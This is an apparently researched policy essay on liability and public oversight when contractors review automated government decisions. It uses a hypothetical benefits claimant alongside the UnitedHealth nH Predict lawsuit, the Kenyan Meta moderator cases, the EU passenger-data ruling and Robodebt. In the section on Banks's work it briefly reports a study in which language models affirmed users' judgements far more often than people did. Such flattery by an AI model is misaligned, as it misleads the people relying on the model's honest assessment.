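Rosa's stop traces back to one click, whether her reviewer was rushed or watching football. The account identifies that click but doesn't show whether the reviewer was unlucky or careless, which depends on the quota, the screen and the time spent. A longer exchange between the system and the reviewer might make carelessness easier to prove. If the system had asked whether the date of birth matched and the reviewer had answered "yes" without looking, the log would contain a specific false answer. The trade-off therefore seems less absolute than Chiodo and colleagues suggest, at least for simple factual checks. They warn against scapegoating but make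 an exception for people who were malicious or seriously negligent, though they still expect designers to build in safeguards against such people.

Proving carelessness may not be enough to win compensation, especially when careful reviewers also miss most errors. In an ordinary negligence claim, Rosa would have to show that a careful review would probably have saved her payments. If the screen hides the date of birth and careful reviewers catch only 30% of such errors, a careful reviewer would probably have missed hers too. Of 100 claimants in her position, about 30 would have had their errors corrected by a careful review, but none could show that they were among the 30.

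Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from English cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos was responsible. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within three months, Parliament let mesothelioma victims recover the full amount from any responsible employer. The difference matters when one party has no money. If the agency, vendor and contractor were each responsible for a third of Rosa's $1,500 and the contractor went bankrupt, she would receive $1,000 under the Lords' rule and $1,500 under Parliament's.

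### Controllers and processors

European data protection law also lets the victim recover the full amount. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The agency is a controller. A contractor that reviews files under the agency's rules is normally a processor, as is a vendor that hosts the software. A vendor that sells a program and never handles the data is usually neither.

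The agency must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and its contract must require them to follow documented instructions and submit to audits. A contractor needs the agency's permission to subcontract and answers to the agency for the subcontractor's failures. A contractor that uses the files for its own purposes, such as training review software it plans to sell, becomes a controller for that use.

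Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the agency is liable for damage from any processing that breaches the regulation. The contractor is liable only if it breached a duty that the regulation places on processors or departed from the agency's lawful instructions. If a reviewer pasted Rosa's file into an unapproved chatbot, the contractor would probably be liable for any resulting harm. Either organisation can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. If both are responsible for the same damage, Rosa can claim the full amount from either one, and they can then divide the cost between themselves.

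Rosa still has to show a breach of data protection law, not just a bad decision. She has a good argument because the agency used somebody else's tax record, and the GDPR requires accurate data. If a claimant's data were correct but the reviewer ignored their illness, they would need a different argument, such as that the review was too superficial to count as human involvement.

### Who pays in the end

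An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the contractor indemnifies the agency, the agency still has a duty to Rosa, and she can still pursue the agency. The agency then recovers its losses from the contractor.

An indemnity may not shift the whole cost to the contractor. Suppose 100 claimants each win $1,500 from the agency, and the contractor's indemnity is capped at its annual fee of $50,000. The agency pays the remaining $100,000, or the full $150,000 if the contractor is insolvent. But a full indemnity from a contractor that can afford it gives the agency less reason to check the work. Sharing the cost gives both a reason to prevent mistakes.

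A dominant vendor might also use its bargaining power to make every customer indemnify it, even for faults in its own matching rule. Colorado's SB 26-189 limits the use of indemnities to shift liability. Such limits help preserve each firm's incentive to fix what it controls.

### Contractors who followed orders

A contractor for a US federal agency may have another defence. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), landowners sued a company whose river works for the government had washed away some of their land, and the Supreme Court ruled for the company. Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues explain in *Feb 25 Supreme Court Update* (2026) that under the *Yearsley* rule, a federal contractor isn't liable for acts that the government lawfully authorised and directed.

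The Supreme Court returned to the rule in February 2026. Immigration detainees had sued GEO Group, which runs detention centres for the US government, over alleged forced labour at one in Colorado. GEO argued that it was following the immigration agency's instructions, according to SCOTUSblog. The trial court rejected this defence, and GEO wanted to appeal before the case went any further.

All nine justices ruled against GEO, as Lyskawa (2026) reports in *High Court Says GEO Group Can't Appeal Immunity Ruling*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). A contractor whose *Yearsley* defense is rejected early must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal. The opinion also says that the rule "will never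 shield unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. The court did not decide whether GEO had broken the law.

If the agency's contract required ninety seconds a file and Rosa's reviewer took four seconds, the contractor departed from its instructions and *Yearsley* shouldn't protect it. If the reviewer took the full ninety seconds, the contractor has a better argument, but it could still fail if the law required a fuller review than the agency ordered. *Yearsley* also matters only if Rosa has a valid claim, which *Chilicky* makes doubtful for a lost benefit.

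Law360's *How Justices GEO Ruling Resets Govt Contractor Litigation* (2026) predicts that the decision will change how contractors price risk, and discusses how its reasoning might apply to a related defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). *Boyle* protects a supplier whose product met reasonably precise specifications approved by the government, provided the supplier disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. Courts developed this defence for military equipment, and it may not cover benefits software. If it did, a vendor would have a reason to tell the agency about the confused namesakes.

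### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Members of UnitedHealth's private Medicare plans are trying to hold the insurer to a promise of human review. Its plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors decided what care members received, but the members allege that the decisions came from a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

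A company called naviHealth supplied both the program and the reviewers. It began working for UnitedHealth as an outside contractor in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. It has also worked for other insurers, including Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also explains that the lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Like Cigna's reversal rate, it leaves out everyone who didn't appeal, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

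The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because the court could judge them by comparing UnitedHealth's conduct with the company's own documents. Members could therefore try to enforce the insurer's description of its review process, whoever employed the reviewers. Rosa would find it harder to bring such a claim, because people who receive public benefits don't usually have a contract with the agency.

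The court also excused members from completing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. The members alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that came close to the final stage, so that none could reach a judge. The court had to assume at that point that the allegations were true.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but not deny it. Only naviHealth's roughly 122 medical directors, who are doctors, can deny care, and UnitedHealth maintains that they don't rely on nH Predict.

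Even if a doctor made every denial, the program may have affected who was denied care and when. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs a nursing facility, and after that review they can send the case to a doctor, who can end coverage. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, though the target may have applied to an average across many patients.

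A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The finding supports the members' case, but it doesn't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's staff and targets.

The case is still far from trial. Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* gave the members until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents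 courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The members measure part of their loss as overpaid premiums (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). If the defence succeeds, they could lose that part of their claim even if they prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise.

### The moderators who sued Meta in Kenya

Courts in Kenya have considered whether a company can avoid responsibility to reviewers by hiring them through a contractor. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it had no business presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators.

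In June 2023 a labour court judge provisionally found that Meta was the moderators' true employer. Meta had supplied the work and software, set the performance standards, and paid the moderators through Sama. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and allowed both cases to proceed, but did not decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone.

These cases suggest that a court may look beyond a contract to see who controlled the work. The same facts could help someone harmed by a faulty review, since a company that sets the targets and supplies the screen that reviewers use can hardly claim that the contractor alone was responsible for quality. But an employer's duties to its workers come from employment law, so a user whose post a moderator wrongly removed would need a separate legal basis for a claim.

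In another Kenyan case, Abrham Meareg alleges that Facebook spread posts threatening his father, an Ethiopian professor, and failed to remove them in time. Attackers killed his father in 2021. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The claim concerns Facebook's recommendation system and inadequate moderation, so a win might not help someone challenging a decision that a contractor had reviewed.

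### Getting hold of the evidence

To show what went wrong, Rosa needs to know how long the reviewer spent on her file and what the screen showed. The contractor probably has records of both. The GDPR requires a processor to delete or return personal data, whichever the controller chooses, when its contract ends. If the agency chooses deletion without first copying the review logs, Rosa may lose her best evidence when the agency changes contractor.

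Rosa may never learn the reviewer's name. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer of a Finnish bank who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not normally to the names. Someone who needs the names to exercise their rights may be able to get them, though the employees' interests must still be considered. This seems a reasonable balance, because Rosa can learn more from "opened for four seconds" than from a name, and anonymity protects reviewers from taking all the blame.

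In the UnitedHealth case, members needed a court order to find out who had taken part in decisions about members other than the named plaintiffs. The company objected that thousands of employees had been involved. In March 2026, more than two years after the lawsuit began, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to identify the medical directors and care coordinators in the cases of 300 members. The court also ordered it to produce pay, performance and discipline records for staff who made recommendations about care, along with documents from its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth missed the deadline, citing the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

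The judge didn't make UnitedHealth hand over nH Predict's source code, data or rules, because she considered them irrelevant to the contract claims. A lawsuit about who made the decisions may therefore never reveal how the program worked.

Elsewhere, vendors resist disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. This prevents the company from judging its own claim, but Rosa would still have to file a complaint or a lawsuit.

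Freedom-of-information laws are more useful for finding patterns, such as the average time per file, than for obtaining one person's records. The UK's law covers information a contractor holds on a public authority's behalf, but not information the contractor holds purely for its own purposes. The contract may determine whether the law covers a contractor's figures on its reviewers' speed and accuracy. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that research data held by a privately run, federally funded project were not agency records, because the agency had never obtained them. An agency that never asked its contractor how many errors the reviewers caught may be able to say truthfully that it has no such records.

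## What would public oversight of review require?

Freedom-of-information laws can't reveal an error rate that nobody has measured. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes requiring an agency to show that its reviewers can do their job, and to win public approval, before it uses a system on anyone.

### Why Green distrusts human oversight

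Green's 41 policy documents consist of 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Another 14 require that people keep discretion, and seven call for human input to be "meaningful".

Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions rarely apply, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government systems. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times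 the true rate. "Meaningful" input requires reviewers to understand the system, but explanations have sometimes increased people's trust in wrong outputs.

The second criticism is that promising human review makes a faulty system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), despite worries about errors and biases in a risk score called COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider it at sentencing because they could depart from it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because the score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and in that case it has to be good enough to do so.

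The promise also protects the people who chose the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The same chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Later evidence makes Green's first criticism look too sweeping. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline staff overrode many wrong scores, and people checking default judgments have since made far fewer errors with an AI assistant. But if review works for some tasks and fails for others, an agency has more reason to test its own. The second criticism would hold even if reviewers made no errors, because they would still be applying an unjust rule, and their review would make that rule easier for the agency to defend.

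### Evidence first, then a vote

Green would first ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system. For other uses, an agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can examine its code and data, with a higher standard for higher-stakes decisions.

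| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

The cases in the benefits agency's queue would fall into more than one cell. Checking whether a tax record belongs to Rosa takes almost no discretion, while judging whether a sick claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline takes a lot. The agency might therefore need different rules depending on the reason for stopping a payment.

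An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must test them together. It would begin with cheap experiments with members of the public, then run a trial with the staff who would do the job. It could adopt the system only if the trial showed that staff can oversee it and that decisions improve. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring reviewers, because their behaviour can change. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a trial.

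The agency would then publish its case for public review and approval. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have since 2018 needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology. A department submits a report on the technology's uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure for making US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its response. This is a weaker check than Cambridge's, because the agency still makes the final decision.

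### Cost, delay, expertise and capture

A trial need not be expensive for a large agency. To estimate a catch rate to within about 4.5 percentage points, the benefits agency needs about 400 files with known errors. If it adds 400 correct files and allows six minutes for each file, the trial takes 80 hours of reviewers' time, compared with 1,000 hours to review the year's 10,000 recommendations at the same pace. Preparing files whose correct answers are known would probably cost more than reviewing them. A small council might struggle to afford a trial, but Green's proposal covers only high-stakes uses.

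A stronger objection is that a good system helps nobody while it waits for a vote. Green's default for most combinations of person and algorithm is to let people decide alone until research shows a benefit, but unaided officials make mistakes too. Software also changes too often for a vote on each update. The legislature could reduce both problems by allowing a small pilot in which officials fully investigate every stop, and by approving a maximum error rate instead of a particular version of the software.

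Few councillors can judge a statistical model, but they can ask whether the agency tested its reviewers, and they can understand an answer such as "they missed 350 of 500 wrong stops". Publication also lets experts outside government help, as researchers did in Poland after a lawsuit made the job centres' scoring method public.

The most serious problem is capture. The agency that designs the trial and writes the report usually wants to use the system, and the vendor wants to sell it. A vote may not correct for this, because claimants are a minority and a majority may like the promised savings. Someone independent therefore has to check the evidence, and claimants need legal rights that a vote can't remove.

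### The people around the reviewer

Green's trial would measure how well people work with a system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on the relationships that the professionals using the system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people they decide about. Banks draws on research that treats expertise as something people develop through dealing with others, rather than a skill they carry from one workplace to the next.

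On this view, AI can weaken oversight by making colleagues seem unnecessary. A score that looks certain may discourage a reviewer from asking for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. The study covers chatbots, though, which can flatter users in a way that a score on a benefits screen can't.

If Banks is right, a trial with each reviewer alone at a screen could produce misleading results. The agency might underrate reviewers who would normally ask a colleague about an odd tax record, and it would miss the damage done when a contractor's reviewers cannot reach the software team. The agency should therefore test the whole arrangement, including the contractor, the supervisors and the procedure for reporting a faulty rule.

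Good relationships can also make people reluctant to disagree. Banks values professional conflict, but a reviewer who depends on a supervisor's goodwill may avoid it, as Polish counsellors did. Rosa needs rights of her own because she can't enforce a good working relationship between the contractor and the vendor.

### The EU's passenger-data ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has described in some detail what a human check must include. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' data to national passenger information units, whose software compares it with police databases and with preset criteria meant to identify people involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the court upheld the law but interpreted it strictly.

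Staff at the unit must review each match by hand before passing it to the police. They need clear and objective criteria for deciding whether the match concerns a possible suspect and whether the software has discriminated. The unit must keep records of the review. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the police must give preference to the reviewer's. The court also barred the units from using self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review.

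According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), whether the system is appropriate "depends essentially on the proper functioning" of this human review. EDRi, a digital rights network, reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that five out of six people the software flagged were false matches, and criticises the reliance on manual review.

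That figure is an override rate. It counts the matches that reviewers rejected, but not the innocent people whom they passed to the police. The court required no measure of those errors, so it accepted an inaccurate system because of a check whose accuracy nobody had established, as Green warns. Still, an inspector could examine the records and criteria that the court required, and national data protection authorities can audit both the criteria and the databases.

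### What Rosa needs in order to object

Rosa first needs notice before the money stops. She should learn from the letter that software recommended the stop, that a contractor reviewed the recommendation, and how she can object. A 2022 White House blueprint, which was never legally binding and is now archived, recommended testing whether people who have trouble with an automated system can reach a human. These people may be the most likely to need help.

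She also needs reasons specific to her case. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, gives the example of a job application. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the system counted four months of relevant experience against a required twelve can check the record or question how the employer applied the rule. Rosa similarly needs to know which employer supposedly paid her and when. Thornhill would have institutions explain why they acted on an output as well as what produced it.

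Access to the file lets Rosa check those reasons. If she can see the tax record, she will notice that the date of birth isn't hers. Agencies often argue that disclosure would help people cheat. Under the EU court's compromise, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, but needn't be shown the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine everything behind the decision, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. The benefits agency could keep some fraud indicators secret in the same way, but it has no good reason to hide Rosa's supposed wages from her.

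If Rosa objects, the decision should go to someone independent who didn't make the first decision, doesn't report to whoever did, and wouldn't gain from upholding it. The passenger-data ruling required this kind of independence when police later ask for passengers' stored data. A court or an independent body normally has to approve such requests in advance. The passenger unit can't approve them because it works closely with police forces, which can second staff to it. The ruling doesn't cover benefits, but its reasoning suggests that the contractor that approved stopping Rosa's benefits shouldn't hear her appeal.

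The independent official needs a record of what the first reviewer considered, and Thornhill wants reviewers to make it during the review. Reasons written after a complaint may describe a review that never happened. A log showing that the reviewer never opened the tax record is harder to explain away.

Finally, Rosa's payments should continue until the appeal is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits, partly because eligibility for them doesn't depend on financial need.

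Continuing payments during appeals costs less when the appeals are quick. Rosa's benefit was $800 a month. Suppose 1,000 people with the same benefit appeal and 200 of them are right. If appeals take three months, the agency pays the other 800 people $1.92 million that they weren't entitled to, and it may never recover much of it. If appeals take one month, this falls to $640,000. The agency therefore gains from hiring enough officials to decide appeals quickly, whereas an agency that stops payments until the appeal is decided saves money by being slow.

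### Public controls on contracted review

These rights help people who object, but contracted review also needs controls that work when nobody objects. The first is a law that authorises the contractor's role.

The agency should publish the contract and the reviewers' instructions, including the price per file, the expected pace and the rules for overriding. In Aventura, written rules for sorting camera images let a court judge how much discretion the vendor had. Some terms may be sensitive, such as the signs of a forged payslip, but the number of minutes a reviewer gets is not.

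Disclosure duties should also cover review done by contractors. If the agency's own staff reviewed the files, people could request records of their speed and accuracy. The law should make the contractor's records available on the same terms, even if the agency has never asked for copies.

The White House blueprint recommended regular reports on how many people ask for human review, how long they wait, including the longest waits, and what the outcomes are. These reports would reveal a slow appeals system but leave out people who never complain. The agency should therefore also publish how often its reviewers catch wrong decisions and how often they override correct ones, based on seeded cases and audits.

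A public inspector should be able to visit the contractor and add test cases to the queue without warning the contractor or the agency. An agency that wants only the appearance of review has no reason to run a hard test itself. The inspector also needs the power to suspend the system. Otherwise, the agency can keep running the system while considering the findings.

Affected people should help design the tests, because they know about mistakes that officials might not think of, such as a system treating back wages as a regular salary. In the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), ministers promised to gather evidence of people's needs before deciding on changes to services. But an agency can gather such evidence and then ignore it. Claimants' representatives would have more influence if they could choose some of the test cases and publish their disagreements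 alongside the results.

### How registers and ombudsmen perform

A public register of automated systems is useful only if agencies fill it in. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, only four disclosed that they did so, and those four weren't clear about how. Nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published a policy on its use. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the other agencies had nothing to disclose.

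The UK's public record of the Universal Credit Advances Model is much more informative. It describes what reviewers see, which a researcher could use to examine whether the review is independent, though these details don't show whether it is accurate.

Ombudsmen can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit and can ask for internal records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's reports on Australia's job-seeker penalties revealed problems that no individual complaint could have shown. But ombudsmen usually recommend changes rather than order them, and they often start investigating after many people have complained.

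Oversight can come late, as it did with Australia's new aged-care tool. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the software then sets the level of funding. The government made the tool compulsory in November 2025, and assessors could not override it even when it reduced support for someone whose health had declined. The Ombudsman's office confirmed in April 2026 that it was investigating. By July, when iTnews reported on the problem, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. By September, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government had agreed to a fix, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect". Green argues against relying on human oversight but also opposes simply removing the human, so the argument does not support a system like this one.

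### What scrutiny of Robodebt achieved

Australia had good reason to do better, because it had just held a royal commission into Robodebt. Under this scheme, from 2015 to 2019, the government used annual tax records to claim that people had been overpaid benefits. When someone didn't supply details of their earnings, officials or software could spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show her earning A$500 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so the government could demand money she didn't owe.

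Human review could not fix this. According to BTW Media, the scheme had a more manual stage in 2015, when staff worked through the discrepancies, followed by the online version in 2016. The staff used the same false assumption as the software, so a reviewer who followed the rules perfectly would have approved an unlawful debt.

Lawyers advised during planning that the scheme needed a change in the law. The public learned of the problems in early 2017, when recipients and their advocates complained and the Senate and the Ombudsman investigated. In a report that year, the Ombudsman criticised confusing letters and poor help for vulnerable people, and the government improved the letters. But the report didn't settle whether the debts were lawful, and officials kept averaging incomes for more than two years.

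One reason was that an official had deceived the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the other misled colleagues preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. The findings were made on the civil standard of proof and are not criminal convictions. They show why an outside investigator needs direct access to records and can't rely on an agency's account of itself.

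The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people issued a debt. The royal commission reported in 2023. In June 2026, about seven years after the scheme ended, a court approved a second class-action settlement with A$475 million in additional compensation. A trial of a new system before launch would probably cost far less than that.

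iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission made 57 recommendations. The government counts them as 56 recommendations and a closing observation, which would have made cabinet documents less secret. It accepted all 56 fully or in principle but rejected the observation. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organisation, argues in a statement carried by Medianet (2025) that greater transparency might have stopped Robodebt much sooner.

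The government has made many of the changes it accepted. A year after its response, it counted 28 recommendations as fully implemented, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* describes a new review tribunal, which opened in October 2024. Its members must report systemic problems, and it publishes significant decisions. This is an improvement on the old tribunal, where a member ruled against income averaging in 2017 but other recipients couldn't use the ruling because the tribunal didn't publish decisions of that kind.

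The government has not finished implementing the two recommendations most relevant to automated decisions. One called for a legal framework, including plain-language explanations on agencies' websites, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* says the government accepted both, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time that it had promised only to consider them. In July 2026 the attorney-general was still developing the framework.

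Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to enact both recommendations. It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with the power to override them, and a right to quick review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as still before parliament. According to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, the government continues by default to recover a debt while it is under review, so people disputing a debt also lack the protection Rosa would need most.

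### Who must do what at the benefits agency

Robodebt drew many warnings, but none automatically stopped it. In the table, someone outside the agency therefore has the power to suspend the system.

| | Before launch | During operation | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Authorises the contractor's role; approves the system and a maximum error rate | Examines the published results each year | Decides whether the system may continue if errors exceed the maximum |
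| Agency | Confirms that the rules are lawful; tests reviewers under real conditions; publishes the evidence and contract | Gives notice and reasons; publishes error rates; continues payments during appeals | Corrects the decision, pays for losses and looks for similar cases |
| Vendor | Reveals known faults; puts the necessary evidence on the screen | Reports changes to the software | Fixes the faulty rule |
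| Contractor | Supplies the reviewers for the trial | Keeps review logs; reports faulty rules | Hands over the logs |
| Inspector | Checks the trial's design and results | Adds secret test cases; visits the contractor | Suspends the system if people remain at risk |
| Claimants' representatives | Suggest errors to test; comment on the proposal | Meet the inspector and publish concerns | Help to find others who lost payments |

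Suppose reviewers in the first trial have ninety seconds a file and can't see dates of birth. They catch 30% of wrong stops and override 2% of correct ones. Over a year, review would raise total errors from 500 to 540, so the legislature refuses approval. The agency then pays for six minutes a file and has the vendor add the dates of birth. In a second trial, the catch rate rises to 70% and the false-override rate stays the same, which would reduce total errors to 340. But in 150 of those cases, people would still wrongly lose their payments, so the legislature has to decide whether the appeals system can protect them.

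Rosa is one of the 150. Her letter names the employer in the tax record, and she replies that she has never worked there. Her payments continue while an official from outside the review team compares the dates of birth and cancels the stop, so she keeps her flat. The agency then searches for every other stop in which the dates don't match and restores those payments without waiting for anyone to complain. If these cases push errors above the approved maximum, the inspector suspends the system until the vendor fixes the match and the reviewers pass another trial.
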